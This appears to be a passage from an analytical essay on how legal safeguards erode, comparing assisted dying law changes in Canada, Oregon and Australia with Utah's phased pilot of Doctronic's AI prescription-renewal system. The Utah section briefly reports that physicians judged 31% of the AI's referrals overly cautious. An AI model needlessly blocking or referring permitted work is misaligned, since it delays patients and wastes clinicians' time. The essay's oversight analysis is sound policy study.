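The Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-14*, which became law on 17 June 2016, set a stricter rule. It allowed assisted dying only for patients whose natural death had become "reasonably foreseeable", who had a serious and incurable illness, disease or disability, who were in an advanced state of irreversible decline, and who found their suffering intolerable. In the preamble, Parliament called this "the most appropriate balance" between patients' autonomy and the protection of vulnerable people. A practitioner who knowingly broke the procedural rules faced up to five years in prison.

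The main limit, that death be "reasonably foreseeable", was vague from the start. The Act didn't require anyone to estimate how long the patient had left, so the phrase could mean weeks or years. Julia Lamb, who has the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy, went to court to argue that the rule was too strict. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-7* (Nicol and Tiedemann, 2021), a Library of Parliament briefing, reports that the government responded with expert evidence that Lamb would probably qualify. The case went no further. The government had protected the wording by interpreting it generously, as Rizzo and Whitman would expect with a vague term.

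### The Truchon ruling and the 2021 law

Jean Truchon had cerebral palsy and later developed severe spinal stenosis. Nicole Gladu had post-polio syndrome. Assessors found that both met every criterion except nearness to death. Truchon and Gladu challenged the federal rule and a Quebec law that required patients to be "at the end of life".

On 11 September 2019 Christine Baudouin, a judge of the Superior Court of Quebec, ruled in their favour. She found that the federal requirement violated the right to life, liberty and security, as the old ban had, and that both laws violated the Charter's guarantee of equality. The governments had argued that the limits protected vulnerable people. Baudouin answered that assessors should judge each patient's vulnerability individually rather than infer it from membership of a group.

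The ruling came from a trial court in one province. The federal government could have appealed, but neither it nor Quebec did. Bill C-7, which became law on 17 March 2021, removed the requirement throughout the country. In the bill's preamble, Parliament said it no longer saw a need for the limit, which it had called the best balance five years earlier.

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" stayed in the law with a different job. It now decides which procedural safeguards a patient gets.

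| Safeguard | All patients, 2016 law | Death foreseeable, since 2021 | Death not foreseeable, since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses to the written request | Two | One | One |
| Waiting period | 10 days from the request, or less if death or loss of capacity is imminent | None | 90 days from the first assessment, or less if loss of capacity is imminent |
| Consent immediately before MAID | Required | Patient may waive it in advance, under conditions | Required |
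| Expertise in the patient's condition | No rule | No rule | One assessor must have it, or the assessors must consult someone who does |
| Other ways to relieve suffering | Patient must receive information about them | Same as 2016 | Patient must also hear about services such as counselling and disability support, and get an offer of consultations with the people who provide them |
| Serious consideration of those alternatives | No rule | No rule | Both assessors must discuss them with the patient and agree that the patient has considered them seriously |

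Every patient still needs two independent assessments. The law that added extra steps for people who are not near death also allowed them to have an assisted death, which they could not have before.

The justice minister defended dropping the ten-day wait by citing public consultations. The minister told MPs that people had usually thought about MAID at length before they signed a request, and that the wait prolonged their suffering. The waiver of final consent followed a campaign by Audrey Parker, a Halifax woman with cancer. Parker had an assisted death in November 2018, earlier than she wanted, because she feared losing the capacity to confirm her request.

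There were reasons for these changes, but the government introduced them in February 2020, before Parliament had the better evidence it had planned to gather. The 2016 Act had scheduled a parliamentary review of the law for the start of its fifth year, in June 2020. The court's deadline explains the hurry over the foreseeable-death requirement, but not over the ten-day wait, which Truchon and Gladu had not challenged. Moving to drop that wait before the review is the closest the 2021 law comes to erosion.

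### A limit with an expiry date

Few people whose only condition is a mental illness could meet the earlier criteria for MAID, but dropping the foreseeable-death requirement would have made more of them eligible. The government's bill therefore excluded them by stating that a mental illness is not an "illness, disease or disability" for this purpose. The Senate added a clause to repeal the exclusion after 18 months, and the House of Commons lengthened that period to two years.

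Canada's assisted dying law was due to widen automatically on 17 March 2023, so opponents had to win a vote to prevent the change, whereas supporters of a wider law normally have to win one. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-41* (2026), a statement on the latest bill's constitutional implications, recounts how Parliament voted twice to postpone the change, first to March 2024 and then to March 2027. Ministers argued that the health system was not ready. The second delay took four weeks to pass, from 1 to 29 February 2024, according to the legislative record in Parliament of Canada's *C-62* (2024).

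The 2024 law also ordered a new review, which the Special Joint Committee on Medical Assistance in Dying held in the spring of 2026. The radio station CKOM reported that most of the committee's 44 witnesses opposed the extension. In June, Liberal and Conservative MPs on the committee jointly recommended excluding mental illness indefinitely. A patient must have an irremediable condition, and doctors can find it very hard to determine whether a mental illness is irremediable (Aiello, 2026, *Liberals table bill restricting access to MAID for mental illness*).

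### Bill C-41 narrows and widens the law

The justice minister, Sean Fraser, introduced Bill C-41 on 27 October 2026. It would delete the expiry date, so the exclusion would stay until a future Parliament repealed it.

The bill would also make the exclusion stricter by preventing a mental illness from counting towards any part of the definition of a grievous and irremediable condition. At present a mental illness cannot be the qualifying illness, but it might still count towards the decline or suffering of a patient who also has a physical illness.

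The other half of the bill would permit advance requests. A person with a diagnosis such as Alzheimer's disease could describe in writing the circumstances in which they would want MAID, and a practitioner could act on the request after the person had lost the capacity to consent. Advance requests would be available only in provinces and territories that legislate for them. Alberta has already decided against doing so. Quebec has accepted advance requests since October 2024 without waiting for the federal law to change, so the bill would legalise an existing practice there.

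*Breaking down Bill C-41* (Magennis and Carlson, 2026) compares the bill with Quebec's rules. In Quebec, a patient can name a trusted person to alert clinicians when it seems time to carry out the request, and clinicians must check a register of requests once the patient loses capacity. The bill requires a register but neither of these steps. Magennis and Carlson worry that clinicians will overlook valid requests. The group Dementia Justice Canada is concerned about requests that patients did not make freely, and has urged Parliament to address coercion, undue influence and elder abuse (Dino, 2026, *Dementia Justice Canada raises concerns over proposed advance MAiD requests*).

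The 2021 waiver of final consent made this step easier because it already allowed practitioners to provide MAID to someone who had lost capacity since agreeing to it. But the waiver applies to patients near death whom assessors have already approved, while an advance request might take effect years after the patient wrote it. Dutch doctors have had a similar power since 2002 but rarely use it.

The Commons approved the bill at second reading on 17 November by 225 votes to 89, according to Horizon's *Assisted-dying legislation advances in Parliament amid controversy over safeguards* (2026), and sent it to the justice committee. No later vote had been reported by early December. The government has decided to cancel the extension, but unless the Commons and the Senate both pass the bill before 17 March 2027, the exclusion will lapse and the extension will go ahead.

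The deadline has also put pressure on MPs to accept the half of the bill that widens the law. Fraser cited the deadline when defending a limit on debate (Morrison, 2026, *Liberals limit debate on assisted dying bill as Conservatives call for changes*). The Conservatives support the exclusion but want more time to study advance requests, and they have asked the government to split the bill. A Liberal MP who chaired a committee on MAID agrees that it should be split (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases*). Conservative MP Tamara Jansen complained that the government had not released its analysis of the bill's effect on Charter rights. The government released it on 18 November, the day after the vote.

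As long as the same bill contains both the exclusion and advance requests, anyone who wants to keep the exclusion has to accept the loosening of another limit. The Evangelical Fellowship of Canada, for instance, supports the exclusion but opposes advance requests, according to Christian Today's *Canadian evangelicals oppose advance requests in assisted dying bill*.

### Deaths since 2019

Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) records 16,499 assisted deaths in 2024, or 5.1% of all deaths. In 4.4% of these cases, natural death was not reasonably foreseeable.

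| Year | Assisted deaths | Growth on the year before | Of which, natural death not foreseeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,461 | – | – |
| 2020 | 7,469 | 36.8% | 18 |
| 2021 | 10,066 | 34.8% | 224 |
| 2022 | 13,199 | 31.1% | 469 |
| 2023 | 15,427 | 16.9% | 625 |
| 2024 | 16,499 | 6.9% | 732 |

These were still the latest national figures in June 2026, according to *Medical assistance in dying has been legal for 10 years in Canada* (Ireland, 2026). Vachon gives 16,499 as the total for 2025, but that is the 2024 total. British Columbia has published a *Medical Assistance in Dying (MAiD) Statistical Report 2025*, which covers only that province.

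The annual number of assisted deaths rose by 11,038 between 2019 and 2024, and the group made newly eligible in 2021 accounts for 732 of that, or less than 7%. Growth was fastest in 2020, before the new law. The table therefore gives little support to the claim by Vachon, who works at the think tank Cardus, that the loosening of 2021 led to a significant increase in deaths.

The 2021 law could still have raised the number of assisted deaths among people who already qualified. It removed the ten-day wait and let them waive final consent, so fewer of them would miss the procedure because they died or lost capacity first. Health Canada's totals do not separate this effect from growing awareness of MAID or doctors' greater willingness to provide it.

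The 4.4% figure also depends on how assessors read "reasonably foreseeable". Health Canada describes patients in the larger group as close to death, but the law does not require an estimate of how long they have left. An assessor who reads the phrase broadly spares the patient the 90-day wait and the other extra checks. Some people with years to live may be in the larger group, and the published totals do not show how many.

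The stricter procedure seems to filter out some requests. In 2024 assessors rejected 26% of requests from people whose death was not foreseeable, compared with 3% from people whose death was foreseeable, though the gap may partly reflect weaker cases in the first group. They rejected another 419 requests before deciding which group the patient belonged to.

Checks on the assessors come mostly after the patient's death, as in the Netherlands. In Ontario, nurse investigators review every reported MAID death, according to the Office of the Chief Coroner's *Navigating MAiD with Persons with Dementia* (2025).

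Health Canada says the annual number may be starting to stabilise, but that it needs several more years of data to be sure. The slowdown fits Jackson's point that early figures can be unusually low. But growth would also slow if most people who wanted MAID were already getting it, including some who should not have qualified, so the slowdown does not show that the safeguards are working.

### Two arguments from equality

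Supporters of wider access say the mental illness exclusion discriminates. Someone who has had severe depression for decades may be competent to decide and may suffer as much as a person with chronic pain, yet only the person with pain can apply. The campaign group Dying With Dignity Canada challenged the exclusion in court in 2024. In *Remove Exclusion*, a submission on Bill C-41, the BC Humanist Association asks MPs to drop it.

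Some supporters also object to how the committee reached its recommendation. *Dissenting Report*, by three senators who sat on the committee (Moodie, Wallin and Wells, 2026), called its process "highly irregular and flawed" and criticised the quality of the scientific evidence it heard. The senators want the government to ask the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The Bloc Québécois made the same request, according to *Ottawa mulls Charter issues as joint committee proposes ban ‘indefinitely’ on MAID* (Schmitz, 2026).

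The senators have a point, because a committee chooses its witnesses and a majority among 44 of them is weak evidence of expert opinion in general. But the main reason for the exclusion does not depend on the witness count. If doctors cannot reliably tell which patients will recover, some of those who die would have got better. Supporters of the extension can fairly reply that predictions are also uncertain for some physical conditions the law accepts, though that could equally justify stricter rules for those conditions.

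Disability organisations make an equality argument against this widening. The 2016 law restricted MAID to people who were approaching death. Since 2021 a person who is not dying can qualify, but only with a serious illness or disability. A coalition that includes Inclusion Canada challenged this part of the law in court in 2024. It argues that the state offers disabled people death in circumstances where it would offer anyone else suicide prevention. In 2025 the UN committee that monitors the disability rights convention recommended that Canada repeal this part of the law.

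Health Canada's data bear on this only indirectly. Among recipients whose death was not foreseeable, 61.5% of those who answered the question identified as having a disability. This is roughly twice the share among recipients whose death was foreseeable, which is unsurprising given the eligibility criteria. Only 0.1% of all recipients reportedly needed disability support services and did not receive them. That figure is weak reassurance, because much of the information comes from the practitioners who provide MAID, and they may not know whether a patient's home care or housing was adequate. Health Canada also found that recipients do not come disproportionately from poorer neighbourhoods, but cautioned that neighbourhood data cannot describe individuals.

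### Court rulings or drift?

In *Social Determinants of Health and Slippery Slopes in Assisted Dying Debates* (2021), the legal scholar Jocelyn Downie and the bioethicist Udo Schuklenk deny that Canada went down a slippery slope. Both had supported legalisation since before *Carter*. The Supreme Court never required patients to be near death. Downie and Schuklenk argue that Parliament narrowed the right in 2016 and that the 2021 law largely restored what the court had described.

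They also reject the argument that poverty or inadequate services should disqualify a competent patient, because refusing MAID doesn't improve those services and leaves the patient suffering. Critics reply that the law was not meant to protect a choice made for lack of decent housing or care, and that offering MAID reduces the pressure on governments to provide them.

The bioethicist Daryl Pullman sees the same history as a slippery slope in *Slowing the Slide Down the Slippery Slope of Medical Assistance in Dying* (2023). Part of the disagreement is about which starting point to use. Eligibility is now much wider than the 2016 law allowed but, at least for physical illness, hardly wider than *Carter* allowed.

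*Carter* is less clear about mental illness. The Supreme Court limited its ruling to the facts of the case and said that Belgian cases involving psychiatric disorders fell outside the limits it had in mind. Yet in May 2016, before the federal law took effect, the Alberta Court of Appeal read *Carter* more broadly and allowed an assisted death for a woman whose condition was psychiatric.

Downie and Schuklenk show that the widening followed from principles the court had already accepted. That is a good answer to anyone who blames careless drift, but a weaker one to Volokh, whose definition of a slippery slope requires only that one decision made another more likely. Baudouin tested the main limit that Parliament had chosen against the constitutional right established in *Carter*. This is close to the logical version of the slope, operating through the equal-treatment mechanism, and it counts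 against *Carter* only if the 2021 law was a mistake.

However, ministers and legislators decided not to appeal the *Truchon* ruling, to shorten the procedure for dying patients and to permit advance requests, all without a court ordering them to. They were mostly responding to patients who found the existing rules cruel. They made these decisions openly and gave their reasons, so "drift" describes them poorly too. The term better fits the generous reading of "reasonably foreseeable" before 2019.

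The mental illness exclusion shows that legislators can resist an argument from equality even when the law will change automatically unless they act. They have done so twice and may soon do so a third time. But the exclusion is still open to the kind of court challenge that Truchon and Gladu won. If the Supreme Court found it unconstitutional, Parliament could keep it only by using the Charter's override clause, and would have to renew the override every five years.

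## Oregon and Australia: the main limit held while procedures loosened

Since October 1997, Oregon has let doctors prescribe lethal drugs only to patients they expect to die within six months, a more precise limit than the vague phrase in Canada's 2016 law. Legislators have kept that limit but loosened the procedures around it. Australian states started with a similar limit, and some have since dropped it.

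### Oregon's six-month rule

Oregon voters approved the Death with Dignity Act in 1994. A patient must be an adult who is capable of making health care decisions and has an incurable and irreversible disease that will probably cause death within six months. Two doctors must confirm this. Patients take the lethal drugs themselves, so the law permits assisted suicide but not euthanasia. The law originally required 15 days between two oral requests and 48 hours between a written request and the prescription, according to *SB 579 Staff Measure Summary* (Nasbe, 2019), a briefing for legislators.

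Oversight in Oregon is light. Jeanne (2023), an Oregon health official, told the Irish parliament in *Opening statement* that the law adds no medical oversight beyond what applies to other care. Doctors send forms to the state, which publishes yearly figures and can refer breaches to a licensing board.

A 2015 bill in the Oregon Legislative Assembly would have extended the six-month limit to one year, and two bills in 2019 would have removed it. Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon Lawmakers Consider Expansion Of “Death With Dignity” Law* describes a supporter of the 2019 bills, Bruce Yelle, a retired construction worker with Parkinson's disease. Yelle feared that he would lose mental capacity long before a doctor could say he had six months to live, and so would never qualify. One of the 2019 bills died in committee that June, according to LegiScan's *OR HB2903* (2019), and the other did not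 become law either.

Another 2019 bill, concerning patients who cannot swallow, passed the state House but never became law. Critics said it would blur the line between assisted suicide and euthanasia, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Bill reopens debate over assisted suicide in Oregon* (2019).

### Shorter waits, more clinicians and no residency rule

For two decades no American state amended its assisted dying law. Then, between 2019 and 2024, seven states passed nine amendments, according to *Slippery slopes down under* (Jones, 2025). Eight widened access or loosened requirements. The exception, New Mexico's 2023 amendment, freed doctors who object to assisted suicide from having to inform or refer patients.

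Oregon loosened its waiting period first, and since January 2020 patients whom a doctor expects to die before the wait ends have been able to skip it. The bill's sponsor said that fewer people would suffer "needlessly at the end of their lives" (Associated Press' *Oregon removes assisted suicide wait for certain patients* (2019)). Five other states later shortened or waived their waits: California in 2021, Vermont in 2022, Hawaii and Washington in 2023, and Colorado in 2024.

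Oregon dropped its residency rule for a different reason. A Portland doctor with patients in Washington sued the state, arguing that the rule violated the US Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. The advocacy group Compassion & Choices filed the case, according to its announcement, *Oregon Becomes 2nd State to Remove Residency Requirement for Medical Aid-in-Dying Law*. State officials settled in March 2022 by agreeing to stop enforcing the rule and to ask legislators to repeal it. Legislators repealed it in the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2279* (2023), which did not change the six-month definition. Vermont dropped its residency rule the same year.

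Hawaii, Washington and Colorado also gave nurse practitioners a role in assessing patients or prescribing. Supporters argue that this improves access. When Oregon considered a similar change in 2025, its legislators discussed the shortage of clinicians in rural areas.

Some of New York's procedures are stricter than Oregon's. Its law, in force since 5 August 2026, keeps the six-month limit and self-administration (Brodsky, 2026, *Medical Aid in Dying act takes effect Wednesday in NYS*). According to the New York State Bar Association, the governor insisted on three additions before signing it: a mental health evaluation for every patient, an audio or video recording of the oral request, and a five-day wait between writing and filling the prescription. The wait is much shorter than Oregon's original 15 days, but Oregon requires an evaluation only if a doctor suspects impaired judgement.

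Oregon's latest figures come from the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026).

| Oregon patients who died under the Act | 1998–2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2,870 | 400 |
| Median length of doctor-patient relationship | 9 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Median time from first request to death | 39 days | 24 days |
| Lived more than six months after the prescription | 4.3% | 6.0% |
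| Referred for psychiatric evaluation | 2.7% | 0.5% |

Oregon doctors wrote 637 prescriptions in 2025, up from 609 in 2024. The state has recorded 400 assisted deaths for 2025, fewer than the 421 in 2024, but its health agency expects late death certificates to raise the total. Assisted deaths were about 1.0% of all deaths in Oregon, compared with more than 5% in Canada and the Netherlands. Doctors exempted 193 patients, or 30% of those who received prescriptions, from the waiting period.

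Only 37 prescriptions went to people from outside Oregon. In *Death with Dignity Act prescriptions continued rise in 2025* (2026), the agency largely attributes a 29% jump in prescriptions in 2023 to the end of the residency rule. That is hard to reconcile with its count for 2024, when non-residents received 24 of the 609 prescriptions.

The table also shows that practice changed while the eligibility rule stayed the same. Doctors now know these patients for less time and almost never ask a psychiatrist to see them. Neither change proves that anyone received a prescription improperly, but both mean that patients are less likely to be assessed by someone who already knows them or has expertise in mental illness.

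The six-month forecast is also hard to verify. Oregon counts the patients who outlive it, but most patients who take the drugs do so within weeks of asking, so nobody can find out whether their forecasts were right.

### How the limits changed as Australia copied them

Australia and New Zealand passed eight assisted dying laws between 2017 and 2024. Jones compares them and finds that later laws generally began with weaker safeguards than earlier ones. Jones is a bioethicist at St Mary's University in London, a critic of assisted dying, and a former director of the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic institute in Oxford. The paper cites the section of each law it relies on.

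| Law passed | Expected time to death | When a clinician may administer the drugs | Minimum wait | Share of all deaths in first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, 2017 | 6 months; 12 for neurodegenerative disease | Patient physically cannot | 9 days | 0.3% |
| New Zealand, 2019 | 6 months | Patient's choice | None | 0.9% |
| Western Australia, 2019 | As Victoria | Doctor thinks it more suitable | 9 days | 1.1% |
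| Tasmania, March 2021 | As Victoria, with exceptions | Doctor thinks it more suitable | Two waits of 48 hours | 1.2% |
| South Australia, June 2021 | As Victoria | Patient physically cannot | 9 days | 1.0% |
| Queensland, September 2021 | 12 months | Doctor thinks it more suitable | 9 days | 1.6% |
| New South Wales, 2022 | As Victoria | Doctor may offer it, with no set criteria | 5 days | 1.2% (first seven months) |
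| Australian Capital Territory (ACT), 2024 | No limit | Patient's choice | None | – |

Most of these laws allow exceptions to the wait for patients who may die or lose capacity first. Victoria barred doctors from raising assisted dying before the patient did, and required one of the two assessing doctors to have expertise in the patient's illness. Most later laws dropped both safeguards.

The Medical Republic's *ACT passes voluntary assisted dying legislation* quotes the same eligibility requirement as Jones, that the condition be "advanced, progressive and expected to cause the person's death". The Parliament of Victoria's *Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill* (2025), a research note for legislators, describes access in Victoria as "comparatively more restricted" than elsewhere in Australia.

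The trend is real but uneven. South Australia stayed close to Victoria, New South Wales was stricter than Queensland, and New Zealand's time limit was stricter than Victoria's. Jones acknowledges the Australian exceptions, but counts safeguards in a way that exaggerates the decline. Victoria's law had 19 of the 21 safeguards on the list, so a later law could drop many but add only two. Several entries are also stricter and looser versions of the same rule, so a single change can count more than once.

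Jones argues that the weaker safeguards led to more deaths. But South Australia copied Victoria's main limits and still had about three times Victoria's first-year rate, so something else must explain much of that gap. Perhaps patients and doctors there had already heard about assisted dying from Victoria. Looser rules may still explain some of the difference between South Australia and Queensland.

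This kind of widening is easy to miss because each Australian parliament was writing a new law and could leave out a safeguard without repealing anything. In Canada, Parliament had to remove a limit from an existing law, so opponents could point to the protection that patients were about to lose. Someone watching only Victoria would have seen no change for eight years. In the United States, New Mexico set a 48-hour wait in its first law, in 2021. Some critics list this as a reduction from 15 days, but the state never had the longer wait.

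Jones attributes the changes in time limits to the equal-treatment mechanism. If a patient with motor neurone disease qualifies with 12 months to live, it seems unfair to refuse a cancer patient with the same prognosis, so Queensland set 12 months for everyone. It then seems unfair to refuse someone who is clearly dying but whose doctor cannot predict when, so the ACT set no time limit. The order of the laws fits this explanation, but Jones reconstructs the reasoning from the laws and the academic debate rather than from what legislators said when they voted.

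Sources from the time document the next changes better. Victoria amended its law on 18 November 2025, and the Premier of Victoria (2025) announced that the changes brought it "in line with some other states and the ACT". The government's bill extended the life expectancy limit to 12 months for all conditions and let doctors raise the subject of assisted dying, according to The Medical Republic's *Victorian voluntary death laws to be updated* (2025). It also cut the wait from nine days to five and dropped a third assessment for neurodegenerative disease, according to Humanists UK's *Life expectancy access rule expanded from six to 12 months*. The premier said that the existing safeguards would stay in place, which is true of the requirements for capacity and voluntary choice, but not of the rules that the bill loosened or dropped.

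The laws modelled on Victoria's led Victoria to change its own. Victoria's planned five-year review reported calls for looser rules but did not recommend any. The government then relied heavily on consistency with its neighbours to justify the changes. Consistency is a poor reason to drop a safeguard unless the neighbours have checked that patients are safe without it. Jones points out that such checks are difficult, because coercion often goes unreported and nobody routinely investigates whether the diagnosis was right.

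### Needless barriers or the predicted slide

American advocates describe the old procedures as barriers that kept eligible people from using the law. The psychiatrist D. W. Heinrichs makes this case in *Medical Aid in Dying and the “Slippery Slope” Argument*, published in Psychiatric Times. He cites a study at a Californian health provider in which 20% of patients who asked for an assisted death died or lost capacity during the 15-day wait. This is good evidence that the wait prevents some people from getting the assisted death they asked for. But the wait exists to give people time to change their minds, and the 20% figure does not show how many did.

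Self-administration partly makes up for a shorter wait, because a patient who has the drugs can still decide not to take them. About a third of the people prescribed the drugs in Oregon since 1997 are not known to have died from taking them.

Oregon made new people eligible for assisted dying when it repealed the rule that a qualified patient must be a resident of the state. Carey (2025), in *Why there is no “slippery slope” around Medical Aid in Dying*, writes for Compassion & Choices that no American jurisdiction has ever expanded its eligibility criteria, but that is true only of the medical criteria.

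Mark Komrad and three other psychiatrists read the same changes as early signs of the slide in *Did California Dodge a “Right-to-Die” Bullet?* (Psychiatric Times, 2024). They expect appeals to fairness to loosen any limit. Their main example is a 2024 California bill that would have replaced the six-month limit with Canada's "reasonably foreseeable" wording and made people with early dementia eligible. The sponsor withdrew it before any vote. The proposal itself alarms Komrad and his colleagues, while Heinrichs takes the withdrawal as proof that legislators can stop an expansion. Heinrichs has the better argument here, since a single legislator can introduce a bill and even Compassion & Choices opposed this one.

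The critics have a stronger case in Colorado, where doctors judged patients with severe anorexia nervosa to be terminally ill after they refused further treatment. One of them had an assisted death. Heinrichs replies that any competent patient may refuse treatment, and that these patients qualified only once they were expected to die within six months. But if refusing treatment can make an illness terminal, the limit covers more people than its wording suggests. Compassion & Choices itself has argued, in testimony on an Oregon bill, that terminal illness should depend on the natural course of a disease, not on a patient's treatment decisions.

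### Why six months lasted in Oregon

A fixed number helps because officials cannot stretch it as easily as "reasonably foreseeable" or "unbearable suffering". Extending Oregon's law to patients with a year to live would require a bill, which opponents could see and fight. But legislators can still choose a larger number, as Victoria's did. Victoria's limit may have been easier to attack because the law already had a 12-month exception for some diseases.

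The lack of a constitutional right to assisted dying also helps to explain why Oregon differs from Canada. The US Supreme Court declined to recognise such a right in 1997, so patients outside Oregon's limit could not use the argument that succeeded in Canada. By contrast, the residency rule in the same Oregon law was open to a plausible constitutional challenge, and the state dropped it. The lack of a right does not explain why Oregon differs from Victoria, where parliament widened the limit even though no such right required it to.

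Political balance explains that difference better. In 2019 Compassion & Choices declined to support the bills to remove Oregon's time limit, noting that every state with such a law used six months. Oregon Right to Life, which opposes assisted suicide altogether, fought the same bills. Compassion & Choices was still trying to persuade other states, and a wider law in Oregon would have made that harder. In Australia every state already had a law by 2022, so advocates risked less by asking for wider laws. Advocates who accept a limit for tactical reasons may therefore defend it for decades, as long as those reasons last.

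The effect of self-administration is the hardest to isolate. It probably keeps numbers down. California had 2,422 assisted deaths between 2016 and 2021, while Canada, with a similar population, had 31,664, but Canada also had looser eligibility rules. Every American state with an assisted dying law requires both self-administration and a six-month prognosis, so comparing them cannot show whether self-administration helps keep the six-month limit in place. New Zealand offers a small test. It lets patients choose who administers the drugs, and it still had its six-month limit when Jones wrote, four years after the law took effect.

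In 2025, a retired doctor, Paul Kaplan, led a campaign for an Oregon bill that would have cut the wait to seven days and let a hospice doctor's certificate of a six-month prognosis replace the second doctor's full assessment, which also checks that the patient is capable and acting freely. Barbara Coombs Lee, who co-wrote the original Act and used to lead Compassion & Choices, opposed removing that check, although she supported letting nurse practitioners take part (The Lund Report's *National group, Oregon Death with Dignity leader says ‘modernization’ bill strips safeguards* (2025)). A committee narrowly sent the bill to the full Senate, but the session ended on 27 June before it could pass.

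## AI prescribing in Utah: loosening planned from the start

Legislators in Canada, Oregon and Victoria loosened their assisted dying laws years after passing them. When Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions, officials wrote the loosening into the original agreement. A physician approves every renewal at first, later checks each one after the system has issued it, and finally checks only a sample. To judge whether Utah's limits have eroded, we therefore need to know whether the state had the evidence its plan requires before each step, not just whether physicians check fewer renewals.

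### How Utah waives its rules

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, within the state's Department of Commerce. A company whose AI product would break a state rule can ask the Office for a "regulatory mitigation agreement", in which the state agrees not to enforce that rule against the company for a limited time, on certain conditions. The head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign. For medicine, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main purpose of an agreement is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

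The Office's director, Zach Boyd, regards this as ordinary work for a department that "draws and redraws" the legal lines around who does what in medicine "all the time" (Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*). An agreement waives only the state rules it names. Patients can still sue the company, federal law still applies, and the Office can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

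Agreements originally lasted up to 12 months, with one possible extension. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since 6 May 2026, lets the Office grant two 12-month extensions, so a pilot can now run for up to three years. The same law strengthened oversight by requiring the Office to audit each company regularly while its agreement lasts.

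### What Doctronic's system may do

Doctronic runs an AI health assistant and sells video visits with doctors. It signed an agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in October 2025 (*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026), and the pilot began in January 2026. The system may issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose.

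The agreement covers about 190 drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, asthma, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because they can be abused. Doctronic also removed injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics from its list as a precaution.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label of their current prescription. The system compares the label with the latest entry in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. The patient then answers questions about why they take the drug, how well it works, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves the renewal. Otherwise it refers the case to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can send a doubtful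 renewal back to one.

Each prescription carries a licensed physician's name. In the agreement, the state promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI system handled, as long as the physician has no direct contact with the patient. That is hard to reconcile with the Office's statement that the professional standards for these physicians are "untouched". After phase one, the named physician may never have seen the case. This resembles the nominal authority that *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns about, though here the state protects the physician from some of the blame.

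In its proposal, Doctronic called prescription renewals "an ideal starting point" and said that its AI could eventually manage chronic conditions. Booth Gardner had similarly described Washington's assisted dying law as a starting point.

### What the threshold of 250 counts

Under the signed agreement, phase one ends after the first 250 patients, but the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the threshold as 250 renewals in each drug class. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after the system has made it. In phase three they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

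The Office has since changed the first threshold. Each medication group now advances separately, once the company has filled 250 prescriptions within that group. The Office describes the old rule as 250 prescriptions in total, but the original signed agreement counted patients.

This change tightened the safeguard. Under the old rule, most of the first 250 patients could have been on blood pressure drugs, and a rarely requested group could have advanced after physicians had checked only a few of its cases. If the medication groups match the drug list's classes, of which there are at least nine, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance before every group has advanced.

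Phase one ends only when the system has reached the required number of prescriptions and the Office has approved the move. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but it sets no pass mark, so an outsider who can count the prescriptions still cannot tell what result would have kept the system in phase one.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months of the pilot. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing and that the sample was small.

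The first physician to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them. For the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

The 97% figure is biased upward. A second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the score but not lower it. Nobody rechecked the other 91% for renewals that the first physician should have stopped. Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, make the fair point about the disagreements that physicians agreed with the system about as often as with each other.

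At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals. The first reviewer would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would satisfy neither reviewer. In phase one, a physician can stop those 22 before they reach the pharmacy. In phase two, the system would send them to the pharmacy before a physician reviewed them. In phase three, a random sample of 5–10% would include one or two of them.

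A questioned renewal is not necessarily dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, says that the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreement cases as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, which the Office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The Office also said that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

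The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so they would not know about a symptom if the system failed to ask about it or the patient forgot to mention it. The Dutch euthanasia committees have the same problem.

Physicians also judged 31% of the system's referrals to be overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response. The Office, however, welcomed overcaution in a new system and said of reducing it that "we aren't rushing to see that happen", according to the state's data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

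Unnecessary referrals make patients wait longer and take up physicians' time with easy cases. But tuning would let the system approve more cases without any change to the list of drugs. It would also make the earlier reviews less informative, since they were based on a more cautious version. The agreement allows regular updates and doesn't require a changed system to return to phase one.

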